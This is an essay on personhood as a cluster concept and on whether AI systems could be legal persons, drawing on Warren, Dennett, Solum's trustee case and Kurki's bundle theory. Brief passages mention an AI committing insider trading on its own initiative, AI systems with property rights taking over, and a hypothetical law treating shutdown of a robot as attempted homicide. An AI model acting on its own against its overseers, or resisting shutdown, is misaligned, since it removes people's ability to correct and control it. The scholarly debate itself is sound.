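# Personhood as a Cluster Concept and the Legal Status of AI

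## Defining a person by a family of features

In ethics, persons are the beings with a central place in morality, either as agents who can answer for their acts or as beings to whom others owe a great deal. In law, a person is any entity to which a legal system gives a certain status, including companies and states as well as human beings. Lawyers have argued about the personhood of corporations since the nineteenth century, and philosophers developed much of the theory of moral personhood in the abortion debate of the 1970s. Writers in both fields now apply the concept to AI systems.

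People often argue about whether an AI system is a person as if one test could settle the matter. One side objects that the system is not conscious, and the other replies that a company isn't conscious either. Courts have looked for a single test too. In 2014 a New York court refused to give chimpanzees the rights of legal persons, reasoning that they cannot bear legal duties. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki points out that such a test would also exclude infants.

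On the cluster view, being a person means having enough of a family of features, no one of which is necessary. The two legal works that bear most directly on what this would mean for AI are Lawrence Solum's 1992 essay, which applies the law to two test cases, and Kurki's theory of legal personhood as a bundle of separable legal positions.

### Conditions and clusters

The traditional way to define a concept is to give necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it. Conditions are jointly sufficient if everything that meets all of them falls under the concept. The blog post *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022) uses the example of knowledge. Philosophers defined it as justified true belief, found that this was not enough, and looked for a further condition. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a popular alternative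 has been to list several criteria that count towards the concept, none of which is necessary or sufficient.

Suppose that five features bear on whether something is a person. One definition demands all five. A cluster definition demands any three. Now take an imaginary animal and an imaginary machine:

| Feature | Animal | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain | yes | no |
| Pursues aims of its own | yes | no |
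| Has a concept of itself | yes | yes |
| Reasons | no | yes |
| Uses language | no | yes |

Suppose a strict definition of a person requires all five features on a list, while a cluster definition requires at least three. Two entities that share only one feature can both meet the cluster definition, although neither meets the strict one. Of the 32 possible combinations of features, one meets the strict definition and 16 meet the cluster definition.

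The cluster still rules things out. Anything that lacks three of the features has at most two left, which is too few to qualify, so a person must have at least one of any three features. Philosophers of art, who have studied this logic closely, call such features disjunctively necessary. Simon Fokt, describing Berys Gaut's cluster account of art, also notes that two things can fall under the same concept without sharing any relevant property. If the threshold in the example dropped to two, one entity could qualify by feeling pain and pursuing aims, and another by reasoning and using language.

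A closed list of features with a fixed threshold is, strictly speaking, still a definition. For example, "has at least three of the five features" is a necessary and sufficient condition, equivalent to a list of ten trios of features, any of which is enough. *The Disjunctive Theory of Art* (Longworth and Scarantino, 2010) recasts Gaut's account in this way, as an either-or list of minimally sufficient conditions. Only a cluster with an open list or no fixed threshold resists definition altogether, and the best-known cluster accounts of the person are of this kind.

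### Two kinds of person, two clusters

"Moral person" usually means a moral agent, something that can weigh moral reasons and act on them. Kurki notes that some writers also use the phrase for beings that matter morally without being agents. In *Kantian Responsibility and the Self*, Fritz McDonald argues that no one sense of "person" covers all the relevant uses, and proposes treating personhood, moral agency and moral patiency (being owed moral consideration) as cluster concepts.

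Legal persons are a different class, because a legal system can grant or withhold the status regardless of the moral facts. A limited company is a legal person, though few people think it matters for its own sake. Enslaved people in the antebellum United States were moral persons, yet the law did not let them make enforceable contracts. Prosecutors could still charge them with crimes, as Kurki records, so their exclusion from legal personhood was incomplete.

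The grounds of personhood also differ from the incidents of legal personhood. Grounds are the qualities, such as consciousness or rationality, that people offer as reasons for treating something as a person. Incidents are the legal positions that make up the status, such as owning property or having standing to sue. Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor, whom Kurki quotes, draw a similar line and add a third element, the trigger conditions under which the law counts something as a person. The trigger is birth for a human being and usually registration for a company. Neither is much of a reason in itself to treat something as a person. The grounds are the reasons for adopting a trigger, and the incidents follow once it is met.

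The grounds for granting legal personhood can form a cluster, and so can its incidents (the rights and duties that come with it), but neither cluster entails the other. A legislature could apply a loose test for admission that counted sentience, reasoning and social ties, and then give every entity that passed the same indivisible status. It could also admit entities solely because they can suffer, and then grant incidents piecemeal, such as protection from cruelty for one entity and ownership of property for another. Showing that "person" has no sharp moral definition therefore does not show that legal personhood is divisible.

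### Wittgenstein, Warren and English

The philosophical model for the moral cluster view is Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Patience involves no competition between players, and a child throwing a ball at a wall neither wins nor loses. He finds a network of overlapping similarities, which he compares to the resemblances within a family. Lois Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* illustrates the idea with four relatives. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Al and Bob the same smile, and Bob and Elmer the same ears. Jack and Elmer share none of these features but are connected through Al and Bob.

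Wittgenstein also considers the reply that what games have in common is the whole either-or list of their shared properties. He dismisses this as playing with words, like saying that a single thing runs through a thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres. His dismissal is too quick for a closed list like the one in the table, where the either-or statement specifies exactly what qualifies. It is fair for an open list, because people keep applying the word "game" to new activities and nobody has a complete list.

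Mary Anne Warren brought a list of this general kind to the abortion debate. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, imagines a space traveller who meets unknown beings and has to decide whether they are people with full moral rights or something it would be acceptable to eat. Warren proposes five traits for the traveller to look for:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
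- reasoning, meaning a developed capacity to solve new and fairly complex problems
- self-motivated activity, relatively independent of genetic or direct external control
- the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics
- a concept of oneself, and self-awareness

A being does not need all five traits to be a person. Warren thinks consciousness and reasoning alone may be enough, and that adding self-motivated activity quite probably is. No single trait has to be necessary, although Warren considers these three good candidates. Warren's argument about abortion depends only on a much weaker claim, that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. Being genetically human is not on the list, and Warren concludes that people of the next century should be ready to recognise highly advanced, self-aware robots or computers as people in the fullest sense.

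Warren's position is not clearly a cluster account. If consciousness and reasoning turned out to be necessary and jointly sufficient, those two traits would form an ordinary definition, and the others would serve only as evidence. Warren later offered a revised list of six traits (sentience, emotionality, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency), which moves further from a definition. According to a summary by Oxford University Press, none of the six is logically necessary, and the more of them a being has, the more confidently we can call it a person.

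Jane English (1975), in *Abortion and the Concept of a Person*, cites Wittgenstein on games and argues that both sides of the abortion debate defined the concept too rigidly. Opponents of abortion looked for a sufficient condition that fetuses meet, and defenders looked for a necessary one that fetuses fail. English instead describes a person as a cluster of features, which she sorts into five groups. The biological features include human descent, having a head and hands, and eating and sleeping. The psychological ones include sentience, language and the ability to joke or doubt. The rational ones include giving up a present interest for a larger future gain, and the social ones include sympathising with others and drawing sympathy from them. The legal ones include being able to sue, make contracts, inherit and own property. The cluster has no core of necessary and sufficient features. An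 irrational human being can still be a person, and an advanced robot might have most of the features without being one.

Two details of this account matter more for AI than they did for abortion. First, English allows that a few necessary and sufficient conditions exist, and gives being alive as a necessary one and being a US senator as a sufficient one. Requiring life makes no difference in the abortion debate, because every fetus in question is alive, but it could settle whether a machine is a person, and English gives no argument for it. Second, English lists legal incidents, such as owning property and suing, alongside sentience and reasoning. This is reasonable in a description of what persons are typically like, but it would be partly circular in a test of whether an AI system should be able to own property, because the system's inability to own property would count against it.

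### Necessary conditions for persons and for AI

Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) instead defends six necessary conditions. A person must be rational and have states such as beliefs and desires. Others must take a stance towards it in which they explain its behaviour by those states, and it must be able to take the same stance towards others. It must also be able to communicate in language and be conscious in a special way, which Dennett identifies with self-consciousness.

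The conditions build on each other. Dennett treats the first three as a package that even a chess computer has, because the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to win and reasons well. Reciprocity requires more, such as beliefs about someone else's beliefs. Language requires reciprocity, because on Paul Grice's theory a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise that very intention. Self-consciousness requires language, because it consists of questioning and persuading oneself as one would another person. Self-consciousness matters morally because we hold agents responsible only if they can give reasons for their actions and be open to argument about them.

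This structure allows much less variety than a cluster does. Six independent features would allow 64 combinations, while Dennett's ordering allows only five if each condition is either met or not met. A person must meet all six conditions. The animal and the machine in the table could not both be persons on this account.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward (2025) adapts the approach to machines by proposing three necessary conditions for personhood. The first is agency, which a system has to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly to achieve coherent goals. The second is theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states to others and to use this ability in communication. The third is self-awareness, which Ward divides into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, introspecting, and reflecting on one's own goals in a way that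 can change them. Ward doubts that the three are sufficient, since embodiment and identity may matter too. If a model met every condition, it would still be unclear whether each running copy was a separate person.

Ward's review of the evidence stops at January 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. Language models of the time sometimes beat humans on psychological tests of theory of mind, but small wording changes could alter the results. Models that researchers trained to make risky choices could describe that tendency, even though the training data never mentioned it. Ward knew of no evaluation of self-reflection and judged the overall evidence inconclusive.

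### What a cluster can decide

One objection to cluster concepts is that without weights or a threshold they settle no hard case. A machine with every trait on Warren's 1973 list except consciousness would have four of the five traits, but it would not be a person if consciousness is necessary, which Warren thinks plausible. Adding weights does not solve the problem. If consciousness is worth three points, the other traits are worth one each, and personhood requires five, the machine scores four and fails. Anything else without consciousness would fail too, so consciousness is again a necessary condition. If personhood requires only four points, the machine is a person. The dispute about machine consciousness becomes a dispute about where to set the threshold, which the list does not help settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* raises the related objection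 that definitions by list do not explain why an item is on the list and give no guidance on new cases.

Defenders can reply that the cluster explains why the hard cases are hard. Nearly all the features occur together in a healthy human adult, so ordinary use of the word "person" never had to rank them. A fetus or a machine has some of the features but lacks others, and past usage does not settle whether it is a person. Jane English draws this conclusion about the fetus, which she places in a "penumbra" of the concept, and argues about abortion on other grounds, mainly self-defence and the consideration we owe to non-persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lends the reply some support, since it holds that a definition of a vague class is better if it allows borderline cases.

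The reply works as an explanation, but it doesn't settle how to treat the machine. The best way forward is probably to follow Wittgenstein's remark that we can draw a boundary "for a special purpose." People used the pace as a measure before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres, and they could fix it when they needed to. A threshold for holding an AI system responsible might reasonably differ from a threshold for protecting it from harm, and each would need its own argument.

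Necessary conditions are only somewhat better than a family of features at settling whether a system is a person. They can rule a system out. If self-reflection is necessary, a system without it is not a person. But they have as much trouble showing that a system is a person. Dennett denies that the six conditions are jointly sufficient, because the concept of a person is an ideal that real beings only approach, and any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. Ward defines agency and theory of mind as matters of degree, so someone must again decide how much is enough.

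*On the very idea of criteria for personhood* rejects the shared assumption that we identify persons by checking their traits. It argues that we normally recognise a creature as a person first, and that the usual criteria are parts of an ideal of personhood. This is plausible for human infants but much less helpful for AI systems, because immediate recognition is weak evidence of personhood when something was built to resemble us. Developers train these systems on human-generated data, and, as Ward observes, people easily anthropomorphise them.

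### Rights, duties and competences

A legal duty is something the law requires of someone. A claim-right is a right that corresponds to another person's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, for example, Ali has a claim-right to payment. Some things we call rights are only permissions. In an example from Kurki, Jane may look at her neighbour's garden, but the neighbour may put up a fence. A legal competence is the ability to change legal relations by acts intended to change them, such as signing a contract. An infant can have claim-rights but lacks most competences, so an adult must administer those rights.

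There are two main theories of what it is to hold a claim-right. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. On the will theory, Ali holds a right because he controls Maria's duty: he can demand the money or waive the debt. On the interest theory, he holds it because her duty serves his interests. Animals have an interest in avoiding pain but cannot demand or waive anything, so they can hold claim-rights on the interest theory but not on the will theory.

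An AI system that could negotiate, enforce and waive debts while feeling nothing would be a fair candidate for rights on the will theory, but the interest theory would first require that something could be good or bad for it. A system that could suffer but had no control over anyone's duties would, like an animal, be a candidate on the interest theory but not on the will theory. Kurki warns that the right theory of rights would not by itself determine which AI systems can be legal persons, because many legal writers hold that a legal system can make virtually anything a person.

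## Solum's two tests: the trustee and the constitutional claimant

If a legal system can make virtually anything a person, the useful question is whether it should give an AI system particular rights and duties. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked this about two imaginary systems, one that manages a trust and one that argues in court that nobody may own it. Solum aimed to make the debate about thinking machines more concrete by asking what would depend on its outcome.

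Solum never calls personhood a cluster concept. He comes closest when he writes that the bundle of rights and duties varies with the entity and that our concept of a person is "fuzzy at the edges." The cluster reading is therefore a reconstruction, and the two cases only partly support it.

Solum starts from a definition by the American legal scholar John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person, in the technical legal sense, is "a subject of legal rights and duties." Companies and human beings have different rights and duties, although both can usually own property, sue and be sued. Some objects have also been legal persons. Roman temples had legal rights, and admiralty courts could find a ship guilty. Gray thought it a fiction to call something a person unless it had intelligence and will. Solum builds the trustee case around intelligence, in the sense of competence at complex tasks,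 and the constitutional case around will, which here involves consciousness and the ability to mean something.

### An AI system as trustee

A trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. The settlor sets up the trust and lays down its terms. Solum imagines a computer program taking over a trustee's work in three stages. At first it invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Then it becomes a better investor than humans, settlors tell trustees to follow its advice, and one human signs the papers for thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor names the program itself as trustee, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle. Practising lawyers now discuss something similar. McGuireWoods' *Once Removed* (2025) describes an AI trustee that learns the settlor's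 wishes and decides as the settlor would.

American trust law allows governments and companies to be trustees, so a trustee need not be human. But a trustee must answer for its mistakes, and a program that lost the beneficiaries' money would have nothing to repay them with. Solum replies that the program could be insured, which might cost less than insuring a human trustee. Insurance deals with negligence, where the main purpose of liability is to compensate the victim. Theft is harder to deal with, because insurance may not cover intentional wrongdoing and courts cannot jail a program.

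How much this matters depends on why we punish. If the purpose is deterrence, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring, which is a reason to prefer it. If it is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public that trustees have serious responsibilities, punishing a program seems pointless. Solum suggests that both theories might simply recommend not punishing it, but admits a deep problem, because our idea of a competent human being is connected to our views about responsibility and desert. The comparison with companies is probably the best reply. Courts convict companies of crimes, even though it is doubtful that a company can deserve punishment, and the owners bear the cost, as the owners of an AI system could.

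The claim that the program cannot steal is less convincing. It is plausible for a narrow program built only to carry out the trust, but Solum concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AI systems. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, a later essay that revisits both cases, discusses modifying, disconnecting or deleting a system that misbehaves. Those measures would prevent further harm, whether or not they count as punishment.

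A trustee also needs judgment. Solum takes an example from a standard summary of American trust law, in which a trust requires the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution the bonds are worthless, and a court would tell the trustee to stop buying them. A program might keep buying because the price is low. The settlor could write more flexible terms, but can't anticipate everything. The terms could also bring in a human when the program gets stuck, but this works only if the program detects that something is wrong. To do so every time, it would have to handle novel situations in general, which no program was close to doing in 1992.

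Other decisions require a sense of fairness. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and then passes the capital to her son. If she unexpectedly needs more income, the trustee may be able to provide it only by letting the capital grow more slowly, and the law requires the trustee to be impartial between them. The program would also have to decide when to settle lawsuits and notice when its own lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum points out that human trustees often handle lawsuits badly. Alternatively, the trust could end automatically when someone sues, or a human could take over until the case was finished.

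A critic could object that under these arrangements the human in reserve is the real trustee. If the critic means that discretionary decisions are the essence of trusteeship, Solum replies that legal concepts have no essence beyond the purposes we use them for. If the objection is practical, the answer depends on how often the program needs help. It might run thousands of trusts and call on a human for a few, or none. Solum compares this to a settlor who appoints a friend as trustee on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is a lawsuit. If nobody sues, we would not say that the real trustee was some unidentified lawyer who had nothing to do with the trust.

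The test for a trustee is therefore whether the system can do the job, regardless of its inner life. Solum applies this test to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rule book so well that people outside think whoever is inside understands Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. But he grants that the person in the room produces the right answers, which is what beneficiaries need from a trustee.

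Brown (2025) argues that a trustee's legal duties prevent an AI system from being one, and that AI should have only operational responsibility because discretion and judgment are so central to the role. On Solum's approach, the importance of judgment is a reason to test a system for it, and would exclude every AI system only if none could pass the test.

### An AI system that claims constitutional rights

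The other imaginary system exists in a world where AI systems manage factories, write best-selling romance novels and serve as trustees. It claims to be a person, and a lawyer sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States.

The qualities an AI system needs in order to claim a constitutional right depend on why the law protects that right. In Solum's example of free speech, if the law protects speech because open debate gives people useful information, the system only has to produce useful information, whether or not it has a mind. It doesn't need a mind either if the law protects speech for the sake of listeners' autonomy. But if the purpose is to protect speakers' autonomy, the system itself has to be autonomous. Even freedom from ownership could be justified on practical grounds, if AI systems turned out to be more productive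 when nobody owned them. Solum sets these easy cases aside and asks whether an AI system should have constitutional rights for its own sake.

One objection is that only human beings can have such rights. Companies already have some of them, including free speech, but this is weak support for AI rights because a company's rights may only protect its shareholders. A more philosophical version of the objection is that our concept of a person is inseparable from human life. Solum replies that the concept might change if we dealt every day with AI systems that had many human qualities but no human biology. The hardest version to answer is that we protect humans simply because they are human. Solum compares this to the reasoning of American slave owners, but admits to having no argument that would persuade someone who thinks morality covers only humans. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds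 that state legislators took a similar view when they denied AI personhood because it is not genetically human, a test that companies would fail too.

Solum also considers the fear that AI systems with legal rights would take over, and replies that if the danger were real, we should not create them. This reply is inadequate because people might create dangerous systems anyway, and rights such as owning property could then make those systems more dangerous.

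### What an AI system might lack

Most of the constitutional discussion concerns six things that an AI system might lack: a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests and free will. Solum rejects souls and interests as legal tests because citizens disagree too deeply about them. He argues that courts should give reasons that people of different religions and philosophies can accept. A theory of the soul does not meet that standard, and neither does any particular theory of the good life, which a court would need to identify an AI system's interests.

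Consciousness is different because, for Solum, the key question is whether the system could experience its life as a good to itself. If not, there seems to be no reason to give it rights for its own sake, because such rights presuppose that it has ends, and having ends requires self-consciousness. If neurons can produce consciousness, perhaps transistors can too, although there is reason for initial doubt because only brains have done so until now. At the trial, the system would testify that it was conscious, and the owner's lawyer would say that it was only acting. The system's lawyer would answer that we know our neighbours are conscious only from what they say and do. Jurors would probably rely on their everyday experience of AI systems.

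The step from having a good of its own to being self-conscious needs more argument. On the interest theory of rights, a mouse's pain could be enough to give it some protection, even if the mouse has no concept of itself. Requiring self-consciousness is more plausible for the right not to be owned, which matters most to a being with plans of its own.

Intentionality is the quality of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Searle's objection is that a program's words are not about anything. Solum predicts that judges and juries would have little patience with this objection if everyone already said that their car "knows" the short cuts. Infants have constitutional rights without the usual liabilities, which counts against the further argument that a system without real intentions should not have rights because it cannot bear duties.

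Solum doubts that personhood requires emotion. Immanuel Kant counted all rational beings as persons, and Mr Spock of *Star Trek* would deserve to be treated as a person even if he had no emotions. If emotion is necessary, an AI system might have it, unless human emotions depend on hormones and other chemistry that computers lack. As for free will, human actions have causes too. The most plausible view is that an action is free if conscious reasoning and deliberation cause it, and an AI system could meet that standard. Someone might install a device that forced it to obey, but that possibility would not make it unfree, just as the possibility of a brain implant does not make us unfree.

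Several of these objections rest on the idea that simulating something is not the same as having it, just as a simulated earthquake doesn't shake anything. Solum answers that a system that talks like a person can take a person's place in many roles, whereas nobody can ride a simulated wave on a real surfboard. This answer works well for competence but poorly for consciousness, as Solum partly concedes. He says that if scientists understood the processes that produce consciousness, and an AI system had only the outward signs, we would have good reason not to treat it as conscious.

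The remaining objection is that people make AI systems and should therefore own them. John Locke argued that we own the products of our labour. But parents make their children and do not own them. Locke explained this by saying that God gives children life, while Solum thinks we can reject the ownership of children without theology. Being artificial makes no difference either, because if scientists built an exact copy of a human being from raw chemicals, nobody would be entitled to own it. If AI systems are persons, nobody should own them, so the property argument only returns us to the original question of whether they are persons.

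### What passing the Turing test shows

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to identify the human. The machine passes if questioners do no better than chance. Solum argued that a system that passed would be more than competent enough to be a trustee, because a questioner could ask about the Russian bonds and a bad answer would reveal the machine. The essay cited a forecast that a machine would pass between 2020 and 2070.

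Language models now pass. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A system that was indistinguishable from the humans would score 50%:

| System | Told to play this character? | How often questioners took it for the human |
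|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

More time did not help the questioners much. In another 396 games of 15 minutes each, they mistook GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a test in Finnish with no time limit, but it passed too. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were too unsure to be counted for either.

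These results do not show that a model could be a trustee. Solum's inference depended on questioners asking hard questions, and few did. Of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% involved small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When questioners took ignorance as a sign of being human, their verdicts were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test directly measures humanlikeness, not intelligence. The scores of the weakest systems support this, since GPT-4o has vastly more knowledge than ELIZA but did no better.

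This is a problem with the test, not the models. A current model can easily explain why a trustee should stop buying worthless bonds. But a trustee would also have to notice such mistakes unprompted over years of managing real trusts, and we can find out whether a model can do that by testing it on the work.

The results matter even less for the constitutional claim. Solum thought the question too serious for a parlour game to decide, although a court might question an AI system in a similar way. A system that failed because it had never baked a cake should not lose its basic liberties for that reason. Passing isn't conclusive either, because knowledge of how a system works can outweigh its behaviour. The models seemed human partly because the researchers told them what kind of human to imitate, so their success is weak evidence of consciousness.

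### Is this a cluster account?

The main argument for a cluster reading is that no single quality matters in every case. A trustee needs competence but no inner life, while a system that claims freedom for its own sake needs self-consciousness. A speaker may need autonomy or may only need to be useful, depending on why the law protects speech. Solum also denies that trusteeship has an essence. He says the concept of a person is vague at the edges because the relevant features normally occur together, which is much the same explanation a defender of the cluster view would give.

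But variety alone does not make a cluster concept, in which an entity that lacks one feature can make up for it with others. Solum never allows this for the qualities that matter most. A program that invested badly would be no better a trustee for being conscious, and one without self-consciousness would have no claim to rights for its own sake, however brilliant it was. Each kind of right has its own test with its own necessary conditions. These conditions can be vague without making the concept a cluster, just as baldness is not a cluster concept even though it is unclear exactly how little hair makes someone bald.

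The essay better supports a different idea, that an AI system could have some of the rights and duties of legal persons without the rest. Even here the law of 1992 was an obstacle. Solum found no category of limited-purpose trustee, so anyone who could legally run a simple trust could also run the most complex one. The standard summary of trust law even allowed infants to be trustees, so for humans legal capacity did not depend on competence. But an AI system would have to be good enough to run trusts in general before it could run the simplest. Solum suggested that AI systems might be allowed to run only simple trusts, with some procedure for unexpected trouble, and called this "a more limited form of legal personhood." In using this phrase, Solum assumes that legal personhood comes in degrees but does not argue for it.

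## Kurki's bundle of legal incidents

Solum borrowed Gray's definition of a legal person as a subject of rights and duties, which hardly allows for degrees of personhood. Kurki calls this definition and similar ones the Orthodox View. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), he rejects it in favour of the Bundle Theory, under which an entity can have more or fewer of the incidents of legal personhood.

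### The Orthodox View

Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, lists the five versions of the Orthodox View that Kurki's book identifies. On these versions, a legal person is:

- anything that has at least one legal right or one legal duty
- anything that has at least one of each
- anything with the legal capacity to have rights and duties, even if it has none yet
- anything that can be a party to legal relations
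- the set of rights and duties itself, as the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen held

The capacity version is especially common in continental Europe, and the Czech Civil Code uses it. Lawyers usually combine the Orthodox View with the idea that everything is either a person or a thing. They often trace this division to the Roman jurist Gaius, but Kurki thinks it is modern, since Gaius discussed slaves under both headings.

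### Rights without personhood

Kurki's main argument is that three widely held beliefs conflict:

1. Anything that has a legal right is a legal person.
2. Animals have some legal rights, and slaves in the antebellum United States had some too.
3. Animals are not legal persons, and slaves were not.

The second belief follows from modern theories of rights. On the interest theory, a law against cruelty gives animals a claim-right. Slaves had similar protections, and they could also appeal against criminal convictions, which counts as a right even on the will theory. Kurki keeps the second and third beliefs and gives up the first.

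Defenders of the Orthodox View could instead adopt the will theory, so that animals have no rights. But then infants have none either, and everyone agrees that infants are legal persons. If a guardian can exercise an infant's rights for it, a trustee can arguably do the same for a dog, because American law allows trusts for pets. Requiring duties as well as rights doesn't help, since slaves had both but were not considered legal persons. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* makes the same argument about foetuses. On the interest theory, they have rights against certain forms of abortion, yet most lawyers think that a child becomes a person only at birth.

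The capacity version has a different problem. It makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights by making contracts or suffering injuries. But a legislature can protect someone from murder by making it a crime to kill them, without first declaring that they can have rights. Kurki also imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may legally kill. It would be strange to call her a legal person, so legal personhood must include some actual protections as well as the capacity to acquire rights.

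Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, accepts the argument but considers it weak. Once representatives can exercise rights, the argument depends mainly on two marginal cases, American slaves and pet trusts. Hermansson adds another from Sweden, where companies can have some rights and duties before registration even though the statute rules this out. But marginal cases are a serious problem for a definition meant to cover every case, and an AI system with a few rights would be one.

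The third belief is also open to challenge. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, examine the role of values in Kurki's choice of starting beliefs. An animal rights campaigner could say that animals with rights are already legal persons and that lawyers should change how they speak. Kurki's argument does not rule this out, because it starts from how lawyers use the term now. But the term would then be much less informative, because it would apply equally to an adult citizen and to a dog that the law protects only from cruelty.

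Kurki applies the argument to machines in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of the 2019 book. Suppose people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act that bans some especially gratuitous acts of cruelty towards them. If the robots matter for their own sake, the interest theory implies that the Act gives them rights. On the simplest version of the Orthodox View, they would then be legal persons, although people could still buy them, sell them and switch them off. Kurki thinks they would hold rights without being persons, as animals do today. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them and the law gave them wide-ranging protections, for example by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

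### The incidents

Kurki models legal personhood on ownership. Someone who is not allowed to demolish or sell a protected house can still own it, because ownership is a bundle of rights and duties and an owner need not have them all. Similarly, a legal person has many of the incidents of legal personhood but not necessarily all.

The passive incidents do not require any ability to act:

- **Fundamental protections.** The law protects the holder's life, liberty and body. Folková adds that, on Kurki's account, these protections may not be traded off against other people's interests.
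- **Special rights.** The holder can have rights against a particular party, such as rights under a contract that a guardian has signed.
- **Owning property.**
- **Not being owned.**
- **Standing.** Courts will hear claims in the holder's own name.
- **Capacity to be legally harmed.** Someone who injures the holder may have to compensate it.
- **Victim status in criminal law.**

The active incidents require some understanding of the law and the ability to act on it:

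- **Legal competence.** The holder can manage its own legal affairs without a representative.
- **Onerous legal personhood.** The law can hold the holder responsible for crimes, injuries and other wrongs.

Kurki compares adults, infants and animals in this way. The table adds a column for slaves in the antebellum United States, which is approximate because the law varied between states.

| Incident | Sane adult | Infant | Slave | Pet dog |
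|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental protections | yes | yes | weak | weak |
| Special rights | yes | yes | generally no | at most through a pet trust |
| Owning property | yes | yes | generally no | at most through a pet trust |
| Not being owned | yes | yes | no | no |
| Standing | yes | yes | very limited, such as appealing a conviction | rarely |
| Capacity to be legally harmed | yes | yes | generally no | generally no |
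| Victim status | yes | yes | limited | generally no |
| Legal competence | yes | no | very little | no |
| Onerous legal personhood | yes | no | yes, for crimes | no |

Infants have all the passive incidents and neither of the active ones. Slaves were in almost the opposite position, since criminal responsibility was the only incident the law imposed on them in full. Kurki calls this kind of status purely onerous legal personhood. It existed largely to benefit others, because punishing slaves protected slave owners and third parties from crime. An additional incident is therefore not always good for the entity that has it.

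Cases like the slave's, or married women's gradual progress towards full legal personhood, are hard to describe on the Orthodox View. In England, a husband once took outright possession of his wife's moveable goods but needed her agreement to dispose of her land. The Bundle Theory can describe each change in the law as adding an incident.

The theory also rejects the strict division between persons and things. For Kurki, a thing in law is something that people can own. A company is both a person and a thing, since it has most of the incidents and shareholders own it. A medieval outlaw was neither, because he had lost the protection of the law but was not anyone's property.

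### Persons and platforms

Lawyers use "legal person" sometimes for the entity that has rights and duties and sometimes for the rights and duties themselves. Kurki keeps the phrase for the entity and calls a set of rights and duties a legal platform. Jane Smith, for example, acts all her life under the platform "Jane Smith". If she sets up a company called Jane Smith, Inc., she gains another platform and can do business under either name.

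A platform has a name, and its rights and duties are connected, so if Jane's company cannot repay one lender, the others may lose money too. Platforms are also separate from each other, at least to some degree, so the company's creditors normally cannot take Jane's house. Jane can sell the company, but she cannot transfer the platform she has as a human being.

The distinction explains why companies seem so much easier to create than persons. When a corporation sets up a subsidiary for tax purposes, it is hard to identify anything that has become a person. The lawyers have created a new platform for existing people and organisations to use. Kelsen's version of the Orthodox View describes platforms reasonably well but leaves out the people and organisations behind them.

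### Who can be a legal person

Kurki denies that a legislature can make just anything a legal person. His extreme example is the sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. A statute could declare the sip a legal person, but it is hard to understand what that would mean. Legislatures decide what the law is, but legal scholars still have to explain what a given law does, and the best explanation may be that the legal person is something other than what the statute names.

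According to Folková, Kurki limits legal personhood to entities that can have claim-rights or perform acts. An entity that cannot act, such as an infant, can have claim-rights only if it has ultimate value, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Kurki combines Joseph Raz's view that only beings of ultimate value can have rights with Matthew Kramer's view that sentient beings have this value. Sentient beings include nearly all human beings after birth, foetuses in the last three months of pregnancy and most vertebrates. Some human groups can also have claim-rights because they are shared projects of human beings.

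Idols and rivers meet neither condition. In 2017 New Zealand passed an act declaring Te Awa Tupua, the Whanganui River together with all its physical and metaphysical elements, a legal person. Kurki thinks the act created a platform that belongs to the people and other sentient beings who depend on the river. In *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, he contrasts this with places that have set up a separate legal person to administer a river.

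If an AI system had ultimate value, it could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant. Otherwise, it could be a legal person only by bearing legal duties or by using legal competences to run a platform.

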